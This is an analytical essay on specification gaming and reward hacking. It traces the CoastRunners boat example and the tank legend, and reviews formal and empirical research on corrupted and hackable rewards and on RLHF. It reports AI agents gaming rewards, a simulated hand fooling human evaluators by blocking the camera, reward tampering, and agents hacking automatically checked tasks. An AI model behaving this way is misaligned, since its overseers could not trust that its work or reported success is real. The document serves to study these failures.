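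In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern lists dozens of versions of the tank story and the contradictions between them. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the telltale feature is clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed. Writers who give a source cite recent retellings that give none. The earliest printed version he found is a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year omits that word from its version. Jeff Kaufman searched separately and, in *Detecting Tanks*, describes a set of images that he thought might be the origin until he noticed that the 1992 article ruled it out.

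Gwern thinks the tank story began as a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker presented a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin suggested to the speaker that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern connects this with work at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963, where Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the reports. The project's early studies had considered a filter that removes overall brightness from an image, so brightness alone would probably not have fooled the system. Gwern thinks that as people repeated Fredkin's question, it came to be told as fact, and that nobody published a correction because the reports were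 classified.

This reconstruction is plausible but partly guesswork. Fredkin did not name the speaker, so Gwern inferred the link to Kanal and Randall. Nobody can rule out that an army laboratory once made such a mistake. It is safer to say that no one has found a document recording one, although Gwern and several others searched for more than five years.

Some people who told the tank story didn't think its truth mattered. Fraser (1998) wrote that it "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrates the problem so well. Although an invented story can explain a problem, it isn't evidence that the problem occurs. It is also likely to fit its moral better than a real case would, because each teller is free to improve it. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of real events, includes the story as an incident named "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". *Report 422*,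 filed under that incident, is Gwern's article arguing that it probably never happened.

Accounts of real experiments can also become inaccurate as people retell them. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. They made it bad on purpose, to test whether people would notice the problem when shown an explanation of its decisions. By 2017, Gwern had found a writer presenting it as a network that had accidentally learned the wrong thing. The master list makes such errors easier to catch by linking to original sources, which people retelling the tank story could not provide.

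### A list of successes at cheating

Even if every entry were accurate, the list would support some conclusions much better than others. It clearly shows that specification gaming happens, since one good case is enough for that. It also shows that specification gaming takes many forms. Programs produced by simulated evolution, reinforcement learning and other methods have exploited carelessly designed rewards, faulty physics simulations, human judges and the files that hold the correct answers, so fixing one of these weaknesses does not fix the others.

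Krakovna and colleagues write that the list demonstrates "the magnitude of the problem". That would require knowing what fraction of all training runs end in gaming. The list's 62 entries cover only some of the runs that ended in gaming, and the list doesn't give the total number of runs.

An example reaches the spreadsheet only if a researcher notices the gaming and reports it. Programs that cheat in a way that looks like success go unnoticed, and Lehman and colleagues found that researchers who do notice gaming usually fix the bug and say nothing. Both of these make gaming look rarer than it is. But nobody submits the runs in which a simple reward worked as intended, so a reader who knows only the list may well conclude that rewards always fail. The entries also lean towards games and simulations, where failures are easy to see, do little damage and are often funny. Readers can learn little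 from them about, say, a company's software for setting prices.

Of the list's 62 entries, 32 have sources from 2017 to 2019, the years around its launch. Specification gaming may have become more common in those years as reinforcement learning spread, but people were also looking for cases and had somewhere to send them. So researchers can't use the list to test the DeepMind group's claim that better algorithms make specification gaming worse. They would need experiments that keep the task fixed and change the algorithm.

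A few entries give some idea of how often the behaviour occurred. OpenAI's researchers say their hide-and-seek agents "in rare cases" grabbed a box and ran away with it endlessly, when they had not penalised the agents for leaving the play area. Another agent, trained inside its own learned model of a shooting game, found a way of moving that stopped monsters from firing, but only "in some rollouts" (attempts). Most entries don't mention the runs in which nothing odd happened.

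Newer collections record more about each case. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines data on reward hacking from eleven public sources. Each row records whether the behaviour arose by itself or researchers deliberately induced it, and whether a person, a language model or a fixed rule confirmed it. The master list has no columns for either. But *RH-Detect* also pairs the cheating examples with a similar number of honest ones, to test tools for detecting cheating. Its share of cheating examples was therefore chosen, so it can't show how often cheating happens either.

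*Terminal Wrench* (2026) does report how many tasks it tested. Its researchers told AI agents to look for ways to pass 1,860 automatically checked tasks without doing the work as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts, 395 tasks had at least one apparent hack. Further trials and checks confirmed hacks in 331 of these, about 18 percent of the original set. The true share may be higher because the agents may have missed some loopholes. The figure measures how many of these tasks an agent can cheat on when asked to, not how often an agent cheats unasked.

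## Why did the same examples spread through every camp?

The master list caught on more than Krakovna had expected. When it had 50 entries, she tried to explain why, saying it was fun, standardised, up to date, comprehensive and collaborative. People posted their favourite entries on Twitter. They found one spreadsheet in a fixed format easier to refer to than several scattered lists, and contributors could feel that the list was partly theirs. She concluded that materials meant to interest outsiders in AI safety do better when they are fun and easy to engage with.

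She used the list herself to argue that safety problems are hard. People who hear about one case usually reply that the designer could just close that loophole, and she found that this reply looked much weaker against 50 cases. The cases show that designers often fail to foresee loopholes. They are weaker evidence about how many loopholes a single task has, because they come from many separate projects, each of which may have had only one.

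The list also helped her sort cases. She classed the boat as reward gaming and a Q\*bert agent as reward tampering, because the agent had found a bug that made the platforms blink and gave it millions of points. She added that no agent had yet taken control of the channel that delivers its reward, probably because agents at the time had too few actions available.

Readers who commented on the list valued different things in it. One had often made up examples of specification gaming in conversation. They were sure the examples were representative but couldn't say that any had happened, which often weakened the point. The list gave them real cases with sources they could pass on. Another called the examples "an absolute blast" but declined to rate the list as important, because it seemed obvious to them that things would go this way and they found it hard to see why anyone needed convincing.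 A third wanted human cases as well, because people game measures differently from programs. They were all writing on a forum where AI risk is a regular topic, so their comments can't show how people elsewhere received the list.

Krakovna's explanation covers the list but not the boat, which researchers were already using as an example in 2017, the year before she made the spreadsheet.

### A record of uses

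That year at IJCAI, a large AI conference, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues presented *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which formally models agents whose observed reward differs from the reward their designers meant. The paper opens with four examples. The boat comes first and is the only one with a reference to an experiment. In the other three, a robot stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor, an intelligent agent hijacks its own reward channel, and another agent misreads what its human teacher is doing.

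Brian Christian wrote about the boat for general readers in his book *The Alignment Problem* (2020). According to Shah's (2020) review, also titled *The Alignment Problem*, the book begins with detailed stories of machine learning going wrong. These include the faulty reward in CoastRunners, facial recognition that failed on minorities, and the controversy over COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Christian mixed these examples because he suspected that technical AI safety and research on fairness were the same project. He said in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, that he had started the book with this hunch. About half the people he talked to disagreed.

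The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith mentions the boat in one sentence of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), in a passage on proxies, and then links to a much longer list of similar cases. The AI Incident Database lists the boat as *Incident 65*, with OpenAI's own post as the only report. At least some philosophy students now meet it as an exercise, in a Broadview Press case study that accompanies LaCroix's *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025). That textbook treats bias, opacity and other topics in AI ethics as instances of one alignment problem. The case study ends with questions, and the first is how the researchers might have avoided the exploit, for example by rewarding race completion directly.

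The table sets these uses beside OpenAI's original post and three other texts by machine-learning researchers.

| Year | Text | Field | What the boat illustrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning | Proxies that are easy to measure can lead to unwanted behaviour |
| 2017 | Everitt and colleagues | Theory of reinforcement learning | Observed reward can differ from intended reward |
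| 2017 | Leike and colleagues | Tests for learning algorithms | Standard algorithms cannot guess what a designer meant |
| 2020 | Krakovna and colleagues | AI safety | A badly shaped reward changes which policy is best |
| 2020 | Christian's book, as summarised by Shah | Popular science | Machine learning already goes wrong in many ways |
| 2022 | Carlsmith | Existential risk | Optimising a proxy can break its link with the intended result |
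| 2025 | Broadview Press | Philosophy teaching | A proxy for the real goal can produce unpredictable behaviour |
| 2026 | Dharna and colleagues | Anecdotes about AI | AI systems find solutions that surprise their designers |
| Undated | AI Incident Database | Records of AI failures | A system did not act as its designers intended |

The examples did not quite spread to every camp. None of these texts makes the sceptics' case that the boat was an ordinary engineering fault. Carlsmith comes closest when he grants that such failures are generally easy to fix in fairly weak systems with a limited range of inputs. Researchers who doubt that reward becomes an agent's goal did discuss the boat, in an online debate in 2022.

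The nine texts are also less independent than they look. Krakovna, Everitt and Legg co-wrote three of them, and Carlsmith cites the DeepMind post that Krakovna led. Christian told Wiblin and Harris how closely his views match those of Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's post. The boat example spread partly because a small group of people kept using it and other writers read their work.

### Why this example travelled

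The boat is easy to describe without any theory of AI minds. Readers who disagree about whether programs have goals will all accept that it circled and hit the same targets without finishing. Another example in Carlsmith's report is harder to describe neutrally. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to take control of blocks and ramps, although nothing directly rewarded them for doing so. Carlsmith offers this as an early sign that AI systems learn the usefulness of resources, but he puts "discovering" in quotation marks and adds that it isn't clear how much planning to ascribe to the agents. His sentence about the boat doesn't include or need such a caveat.

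Ease of description can't be the whole explanation, because many other entries on the master list are just as easy to describe, including the circling bicycle of 1998. When Wiblin and Harris chose ten stories to advertise their interview with Christian, they included the bicycle and left out the boat. Being easy to describe seems to make an example suitable for wide use without determining which of the suitable examples people pick.

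The boat also fitted ideas that people already had. OpenAI's post referred readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei had co-written earlier in 2016, for more on the problem, so OpenAI already understood the problem when it found the example. Carlsmith puts the boat next to railway builders who laid unnecessary track because they were paid by the mile, and people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Readers who know such stories will immediately recognize the boat as another one.

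Each field also has its own name for the problem. Everitt and colleagues call it reward misspecification, and the textbook case study calls it objective misalignment. *Reward Function Design*, an online guide that discusses rewards for advanced AI, uses the boat as its example of "outer misalignment", its term for a reward function that rewards behaviour the programmer didn't want. All these names describe a fault in the objective, a reading that OpenAI's post had already encouraged by referring to faulty reward functions in its title. Most of the disagreement is about the implications, such as how hard the fault is to avoid and whether it gets worse in stronger systems.

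The explanation that the examples spread because they fit what people already thought is hard to refute, since a writer who cites an example nearly always has some idea that it matches. But if people repeat the CoastRunners boat because it agrees with what they think, its popularity is weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind. The reader who enjoyed the list and found its lesson obvious is an example.

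A third suggestion is that the video made the boat example quick to understand. In an online discussion about collecting real-world evidence on AI risk, one commenter predicted that people would find simple demonstrations almost as compelling as real-world cases, and proposed a set of 20 videos like "the classic boat race clip". But most of the texts in the table reach readers as print, and the story is clear without pictures. Carlsmith tells it in 36 words. The clip may still have mattered earlier, by making the boat memorable to people who later wrote about it.

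One participant in the same discussion had searched the master list for systems that people had used outside a laboratory, and picked out three entries, one about a Roomba that drove backwards and two about Microsoft's Bing chatbot. They added that they didn't understand how either Bing entry was linked to specification gaming. Bing's threats are more serious than a boat in a browser game, but they make a poorer example because there is no score to point to.

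Imagined cases such as the paperclip maximiser, an AI that uses up the world to make paperclips, probably carried less weight with experimenters because nobody could run or check them. The commenter who gave up inventing examples had found something similar in conversation. Christian remembers that in 2016, problems that had been thought experiments two or three years earlier were turning up in real life.

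The evidence is mixed, however. Three of the four opening examples in the IJCAI paper were imaginary. Van Roy's *Reward Learning* (2025), lecture notes for a course on the mathematics behind reinforcement learning, introduces reward hacking through King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and so loses his food and his daughter. Invented stories are evidently still good enough to explain the idea, though experiments are needed when somebody doubts that reward hacking happens.

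### Boundary objects

In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described how people who want different things can use the same objects. They studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence of how changing environments drive evolution. His patron, Annie Alexander, hoped to preserve a record of California's disappearing wildlife, and the trappers who supplied some of the animals had their own reasons, including money. These people worked together for years without agreeing on what the work was for. Grinnell had his collectors record what they caught, where and when, in a standard format. They could do this without knowing his theory.

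Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for the specimens, maps and forms that passed between such groups. Everybody recognises a boundary object as the same thing, but each group can adapt it to its own needs. Its structure is loose when the groups use it in common and becomes tighter when a single group uses it.

The master list fits the description of a boundary object well. Star and Griesemer distinguished several types, including repositories, which are stocks of things indexed in a standard way, and standardised forms, such as Grinnell's field notes. The spreadsheet is a repository, and its columns and submission form resemble those notes. Researchers in digital evolution, hobby programmers and reinforcement learning specialists could all add to it without agreeing on its purpose. Krakovna used the list both to persuade newcomers and to sort out her own definitions.

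The CoastRunners boat only partly fits Star and Griesemer's idea of a boundary object. Like a boundary object, it has a loose structure in general use and a tighter one in particular settings. Everitt and colleagues represent it as a function that raises the observed reward on one loop of the course, and Leike and colleagues rebuilt it on a grid. But Star and Griesemer wanted to explain cooperation, and most people who cite the boat aren't working together. A trapper who forgot to note where he caught an animal spoiled the specimen for Grinnell, whereas a philosopher who gets a detail of the boat wrong doesn't harm a machine-learning researcher's work.

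Christian's book comes closer to what Star and Griesemer meant by a boundary object, because he wanted two research communities to recognise a common agenda. Even there, the boat helped persuade readers, but no joint work depended on it. Star wrote in 2010 that other scholars had mostly borrowed the idea that people can interpret the same object differently, and had neglected the working arrangements around it. By that stricter definition, the list counts as a boundary object and the boat is a widely shared illustration.

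### What changed in the retelling

The details of the story have changed, but in every version the boat goes round in circles, hits the same things repeatedly and neglects the race.

OpenAI called the objects that the boat hits "targets". In the DeepMind post of 2020 they became green blocks, and in the 2022 paper that defined unhackable rewards they became "powerups". These differences help to show where a writer got the story. Carlsmith has green blocks, so he presumably took it from the DeepMind post. He also repeats that post's account of the cause. In his version, "we" train a system to complete a boat race by rewarding it for hitting blocks along the way, as if the researchers had chosen that reward themselves, when they had actually used the game's own score.

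Carlsmith's wording also makes the result sound more general. He writes that if we train a system in this way, it learns to drive in circles, which suggests this happens every time, though OpenAI described only one agent.

Everitt and colleagues add that the boat circled "while losing every race". OpenAI didn't report any race results. The addition is a reasonable guess, since a boat that stays in a lagoon is unlikely to win, but it also helps the paper's argument. The paper then sets the boat's true reward at zero throughout because the boat makes no progress and loses. Later it says the true reward might be based on the boat's final position or finishing time, depending on what the designers intended. OpenAI had never turned its informal goal into a number.

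The textbook's mistake about Atari is understandable, because Atari games were the usual test for reinforcement learning in those years, and a reader who knew that might well assume that a 2016 agent was playing one. The mistake doesn't affect the case study's lesson. The case study also describes the agent as "maximising score", which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's. OpenAI said only that circling earned more than completing the course could, and there may have been a higher-scoring loop that the agent never found.

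The strangest version is the AI Incident Database entry, according to which OpenAI "developed and deployed an AI system, which harmed OpenAI". The agent was an internal experiment, and OpenAI called such behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game. The wording looks like a template with fields for developer, deployer and victim, all filled in with OpenAI's name.

The entry's labels add further errors. One set, which a machine assigned, gives the timing as "Post-deployment", so anyone who used these labels to count failures of AI systems in public use would include the boat. The same machine classified the cause as an AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. Another set attributes the case to "Specification", meaning that the system's behaviour did not match what its designers truly intended, which does not require the agent to have goals. The database has therefore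 filed the case under both answers to one of the main questions researchers dispute, whether the boat had goals.

A deliberate change can be harder to notice. In the 2022 debate, one participant was reasoning about what training would do to the boat, and another had to ask whether this was the normal boat, which collects points in the lagoon, or an imaginary one without those points. The first participant apologised for being unclear. They had meant a version in which the designers reward the agent for winning the race, which OpenAI never did.

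## What did machine-learning researchers conclude about rewards?

Machine-learning researchers who cite the boat mostly conclude that the learning algorithm worked and the objective was wrong. Krakovna and colleagues explain that people who develop algorithms want agents that achieve whatever objective they set. These developers use Atari games to test whether an algorithm can solve hard tasks, so it doesn't matter to them whether the agent succeeds through a loophole. Gaming is even a good sign, because the agent has found a solution that nobody suggested to it. But it is a problem for people who want the task itself done, such as stacking one Lego block on another.

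The boat's score was a good result in OpenAI's benchmark of learning systems, and a bad one only for someone who wants the boat to race.

The DeepMind researchers infer that designers have to get better at specifying tasks as fast as agents get better at solving them. But they also ask whether anyone could build an agent that corrects a designer's false assumptions instead of exploiting them. DeepMind's gridworld paper had tested two standard algorithms for something close to that ability and found that neither had it. If such agents are possible, then taking the score literally is a shortcoming in an algorithm, so the claim that the algorithm was blameless depends partly on how much one expects of an algorithm.

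### Bad luck, bad designers or a general problem?

If the objective was wrong, the natural response is to write a better one and move on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei co-wrote six months before the post about the boat, takes up the view that bad objectives just show the incompetence of individual designers. Its reply is that wrong objectives have general causes, which make the right one hard for anybody to choose. It describes six, several of them with an imaginary cleaning robot:

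- Partial observation: the robot can't measure whether the office is clean, only how much mess it sees, so it can earn its reward by closing its eyes.
- Complexity: the chance of an exploitable fault grows with the size of the system, as it does in ordinary software.
- Abstract concepts: a reward for something like tidiness may need a neural network to recognise it, and such networks make mistakes that an agent can seek out.
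- Goodhart's law: a robot that normally uses more bleach when it cleans more can pour the bleach down the drain.
- Feedback loops: a system that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still, until clicks no longer reveal which adverts are useful.
- Physical embedding: some sensor or computer has to work out the reward, and an agent with enough freedom to act could tamper with it.

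The boat is an example of Goodhart's law. According to the paper, designers of simple systems can often fix such faults in testing, and a company with a broken feedback loop in its advertising system loses some revenue before repairing it. The paper predicts more trouble when reward functions are complicated and agents act over long periods.

Krakovna tells people who would simply close each loophole that she could show them fifty, which supports the same view. But if somebody closed all fifty, each fix would count as a success for patching. Patching works only after somebody has noticed the fault, and most of the entries come from games and simulations, where the fault was visible and the designers could start again. Her argument is strongest for systems that designers can't test this way first.

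A better test of patching would follow one task through several repairs. The master list has no column for what happened after a repair, and the one case described earlier, the Pokémon agent that stopped to watch the water, needed only a higher threshold.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also proposes general defences, which can be tried on the boat. One is a cap on the total reward. Suppose again that a boat earns 200 points when it finishes the course after 60 seconds, and five points a second in the lagoon. With a cap of 200 points, the circling boat reaches the maximum after 40 seconds. Racing then earns no more than circling, and with discounting it earns less, because the points arrive later. Another defence is to combine several rewards, for example by taking the smallest. If the designers add a measure of distance along the course, the circling boat gets almost nothing. This works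 only because somebody has now thought of measuring progress along the course, which the original reward did not do. A third proposal, the trip wire, is a loophole that designers leave open on purpose and monitor, so that they learn when an agent starts to cheat. OpenAI's researchers would have learned little from one, because they could already see the boat circling in the video.

### Gaming and tampering

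Krakovna used the list to separate faults in a reward function's design from faults in its implementation or location. Reward gaming exploits the design. The CoastRunners boat did this, since the game awarded points as its makers had programmed it to. Reward tampering, in her early use of the term, exploits the implementation. She classed the Q\*bert agent as tampering because the game was never meant to award millions of points for making the platforms blink.

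Gaming and tampering need different repairs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for learning rewards from people, says that designers can in principle solve gaming by improving the reward model. It describes whether this will work in practice as one of the biggest open questions and possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. A better reward model doesn't help against tampering, where the agent bypasses or changes the model. The agent might interfere with people's feedback, the observations the model judges, the code that runs the model, or the place in memory where the reward is stored.

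The Q\*bert agent used only the ordinary controls and set off a bug in the game. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues were treating simulator bugs as a separate class and reserving "tampering" for agents that alter the representation of their objective, so Q\*bert no longer counts as tampering under their usage. More recently, Dharna and colleagues have sorted cases by what designers need to fix: the reward if its signal is flawed, or the environment if it has glitches or missing constraints. Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzy, since rewards and environment together specify the task.

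Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (the paper also appeared with "Gaming" in its title), go further and call the line between gaming and tampering imprecise. In principle, a reward function could penalise every form of tampering, provided the description of the agent's situation includes the effects. Tampering is then another behaviour that the reward function failed to rule out. This is mathematically correct, but an engineer will still want to know whether to rewrite the objective or secure the servers.

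### Rewards that misreport

The formal work by Everitt and colleagues covers both faults with one model. Every state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, which reflects what the designers want. The agent never sees it. A corruption function $C$ changes it first, and the agent observes

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

In most states, $C$ may change nothing. In the lagoon, or in the shower that short-circuits a robot's reward sensor, it turns a low true reward into a high observed one. The researchers measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for someone who knows the truth.

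Their first result is that if every kind of corruption is possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy. For example, the robot in the shower might suspect that the shower's reward is false and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes might be the false one. The robot has no information that favours either suspicion.

The researchers therefore assume that only a few states show a false reward, that high rewards are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They then compare an agent that maximises the observed reward with one that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. Both can do almost as badly as possible, though the second seems much safer. In the cases the researchers construct, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a hundred states, each agent loses 0.99 per step in the long run. The second agent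 fails because it treats a particular observed value as the best sign of a high true reward, and a corrupt state can display that value. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

An agent can overcome misreported rewards if it can also learn about a state's reward from other states. Suppose there are two states, A and B, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them misreports. An ordinary learner sees 0 in state A and 1 in state B. Both observations may be correct, or both rewards may be 0 (if B misreports), or both may be 1 (if A does). If the agent can instead learn about both states from each of them, and gets the same answer twice (0 for A, 1 for B), that answer must be correct, because any other truth would require both states to misreport. More generally, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe it from one state known to report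 correctly, or from more than twice as many states as can misreport, because the majority is then right.

Someone who watches a recording of the lagoon from an office gives this kind of outside evidence. The guarantee covers corruption that depends on where the agent is when it receives the information, but not errors from a person who consistently misjudges the recording.

When outside evidence isn't available, the researchers suggest a little randomness. A quantilising agent explores, lists the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. The researchers tested this on a small grid with some tiles worth 0.9 and one false tile that showed 1 but was worth 0, running each agent 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, averaged an observed reward of 0.924 but a true reward of 0.0092, because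 it stayed on the false tile. A quantilising agent averaged an observed reward of 0.915 and a true reward of 0.765. Its results varied a lot between runs because it sometimes picked the false tile too.

Picking at random among high-scoring states helps when the good ones greatly outnumber those with falsely high scores. That probably isn't the case in CoastRunners. If the designers value only finishing, few of the many ways to collect points may lead to the finish line, so a boat that picks at random among high-scoring routes could easily miss it.

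### Which proxies are safe to optimise?

Everitt and colleagues study what an agent can do about a bad reward, while Skalse and colleagues study when a designer can trust a proxy for the true reward. By their definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Whether a designer can trust a proxy depends on which policies are possible, and the designer rarely can if policies may choose actions at random.

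When an agent makes a single decision between two actions, its policy is just the probability $p$ of taking the first. If the first action gives a reward of $a$ and the second gives $b$, the expected return is $pa + (1-p)b$, a straight line in $p$. If the proxy and the true reward are both higher for the same action, both lines slope the same way, so they rank every pair of policies in the same order. If they are higher for different actions, they rank every pair in opposite orders. The only other possibility is a proxy that gives the same reward for both actions, and an agent learns nothing from that. So a safe and useful proxy has to rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does.

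The result becomes surprising with a third option. Suppose a boat can win the race, finish last, or circle in the lagoon, and that these outcomes are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. To keep things simple, the designers give 1 point for a win and nothing otherwise. This proxy never ranks any two of the three outcomes in the wrong order. But a boat that always finishes last has a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 0, while a boat that wins a quarter of the time and otherwise circles has a true value of 0.5 and a proxy score of 0.25. The proxy is hackable because it gives the worse boat the higher score.

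The proof generalises this comparison. If the rewards are unhackable, there is a policy that both rank highest and one that both rank lowest, which here are winning and circling. A weighted coin toss at the start can decide between them. As the weight, meaning the chance of choosing the best policy, rises from 0 to 1, both expected returns rise steadily from their lowest values to their highest. Any other policy therefore matches the mixture at one weight on the true reward and at some weight on the proxy. Finishing last matches it at one half on the true reward and at zero on the proxy, so at every weight in between, the proxy ranks the mixture above finishing last and the true reward ranks it below. The rewards are therefore unhackable only if the two weights are equal for every policy, in which case both rewards rank all policies identically. The coin toss requires an agent that remembers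 the result. For agents that act only on their present situation, the proof is harder but the conclusion is the same.

Skalse and colleagues found that the result still holds if they consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. It fails for a finite set of policies, where useful unhackable proxies always exist. They illustrate this with a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally, a designer can safely reward only the attic and the bedroom. Rewarding the attic alone is hackable, because the robot would get more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because the robot would get more for cleaning the attic and bedroom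 than for cleaning the kitchen, which is worth more than both together.

The researchers conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when judged by a person's broad values, and that learned rewards almost certainly are too. They advise using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment.

They acknowledge that their definition is strict. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though no robot will stumble on that policy while learning to wash up. They write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they noted in 2022 that care had usually been enough to avoid hacking in practice. The theorem rules out a blanket guarantee against hacking for any simplified proxy, but experiments are needed to find out how often an agent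 finds a bad policy and how bad that policy is.

### What happens when the agent gets stronger?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, kept the task and the proxy reward fixed and changed the agent to test whether better agents game more. They used four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For these they wrote nine flawed proxies, trained agents on each one and measured them on the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

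In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the network grew. In four of those it fell abruptly, as the agent's behaviour changed. The clearest example is a motorway where cars merge from a side road. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars they controlled, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped those cars on the side road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway kept their speed, but the passengers in the stopped cars could not complete their journeys.

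The kind of flaw seems to matter:

| How the proxy differs from the true reward | Example | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goals, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| A different quantity for the same goal | Average speed instead of journey time | 4 | 3 |
| A measurement that covers too small an area | Speed only near the merge | 1 | 1 |

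The sample is small and the researchers chose the proxies, so five failures in nine is not an estimate of how often a real designer's reward will fail. Three of the five failures also come from the traffic simulator. But the pattern fits the boat, where points were a proxy for finishing the race.

The choice of true reward also affects which cases count as failures. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and larger networks reduced that risk. The researchers count this as a failure because they chose cost as the true reward, though a patient with good insurance might call it a success. The extra insulin the larger network used, at 32 cents a unit, cost more than it saved on emergency visits at $1,350 each.

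Larger networks weren't the only way the researchers made agents more capable. In the traffic simulation, finer control of the cars lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm under a proxy that put too little weight on smooth flying. But when the researchers trained an agent for longer on what appears to be the same proxy, the true reward rose and then fell, so a designer who tested only larger networks would have missed the decline.

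Checking beforehand that a proxy correlates with the real goal would not have prevented most of the failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 attempts by each agent they examined, and it was negative in only one setting. OpenAI relied on this kind of correlation when it trusted the CoastRunners score.

The researchers also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Each of their three detectors did well on some tasks but scored under 60 percent on at least one, where guessing scores 50. They conclude that extrapolating from weaker agents won't reveal every failure, which is clearly right for the four abrupt cases. They did not show that the same thresholds appear outside simulations or with other training methods.

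### Learning the reward from people

If designers can't write a good reward function, perhaps a program can learn one. This was among the remedies OpenAI had suggested for the boat, and six months later researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had a working method. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was closer to the goal. A neural network, the reward predictor, learned to assign rewards that explained the choices. If its predicted rewards add up to $R_1$ over one clip and $R_2$ over the other, it assumes that a person prefers the first with probability

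$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

If two clips have equal total predicted rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50 percent. If one clip leads by a point, its chance rises to 73 percent. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the predicted rewards, and people received new clips of its behaviour to compare.

The method needed little human time. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks without seeing the real reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were uneven. On Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level. The gains were larger on tasks with no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), its researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by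 hand and got a clumsier result.

DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* presented the method as a safety measure, because a person can spot and correct bad behaviour during training. Two-second clips might have been too short for that with the boat, since a boat hitting targets for two seconds looks much like a boat racing. Christiano and colleagues suspected the same problem in Q\*bert, where short clips can be confusing.

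One agent showed the limit of this safeguard while controlling a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The evaluators saw the scene from a single camera, and the agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, and the predictor learned to reward the trick. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. This is the kind of patch Krakovna's critics recommend, but it required somebody to notice that the hand was empty, which the evaluators had failed to do.

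The reward predictor can fail even when the feedback is accurate. In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, using simulated judges who knew the real score. On Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and rallied endlessly. The comparisons had included no play of that sort, so the predictor's rewards for it were never corrected. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had proposed fixing a learned reward in advance so that the agent couldn't influence it, but warned that the reward then couldn't be corrected later. The Pong result is an example of that problem.

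Learning from preferences has since become a standard way to train language models, usually under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but it did not end reward hacking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that learned rewards avoid the most obvious mistakes but that agents still exploit them. Language models do so by producing text that the learned reward rates highly and people don't. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the learned reward as a weighted average of how acceptable an answer really is and an irrelevant feature that the people giving feedback happened to favour. Suppose the weights are equal, one answer is 90 percent acceptable without the feature, and another is 50 percent acceptable with it. The scores are then 0.45 and 0.75, so training pushes the model towards the worse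 answer.

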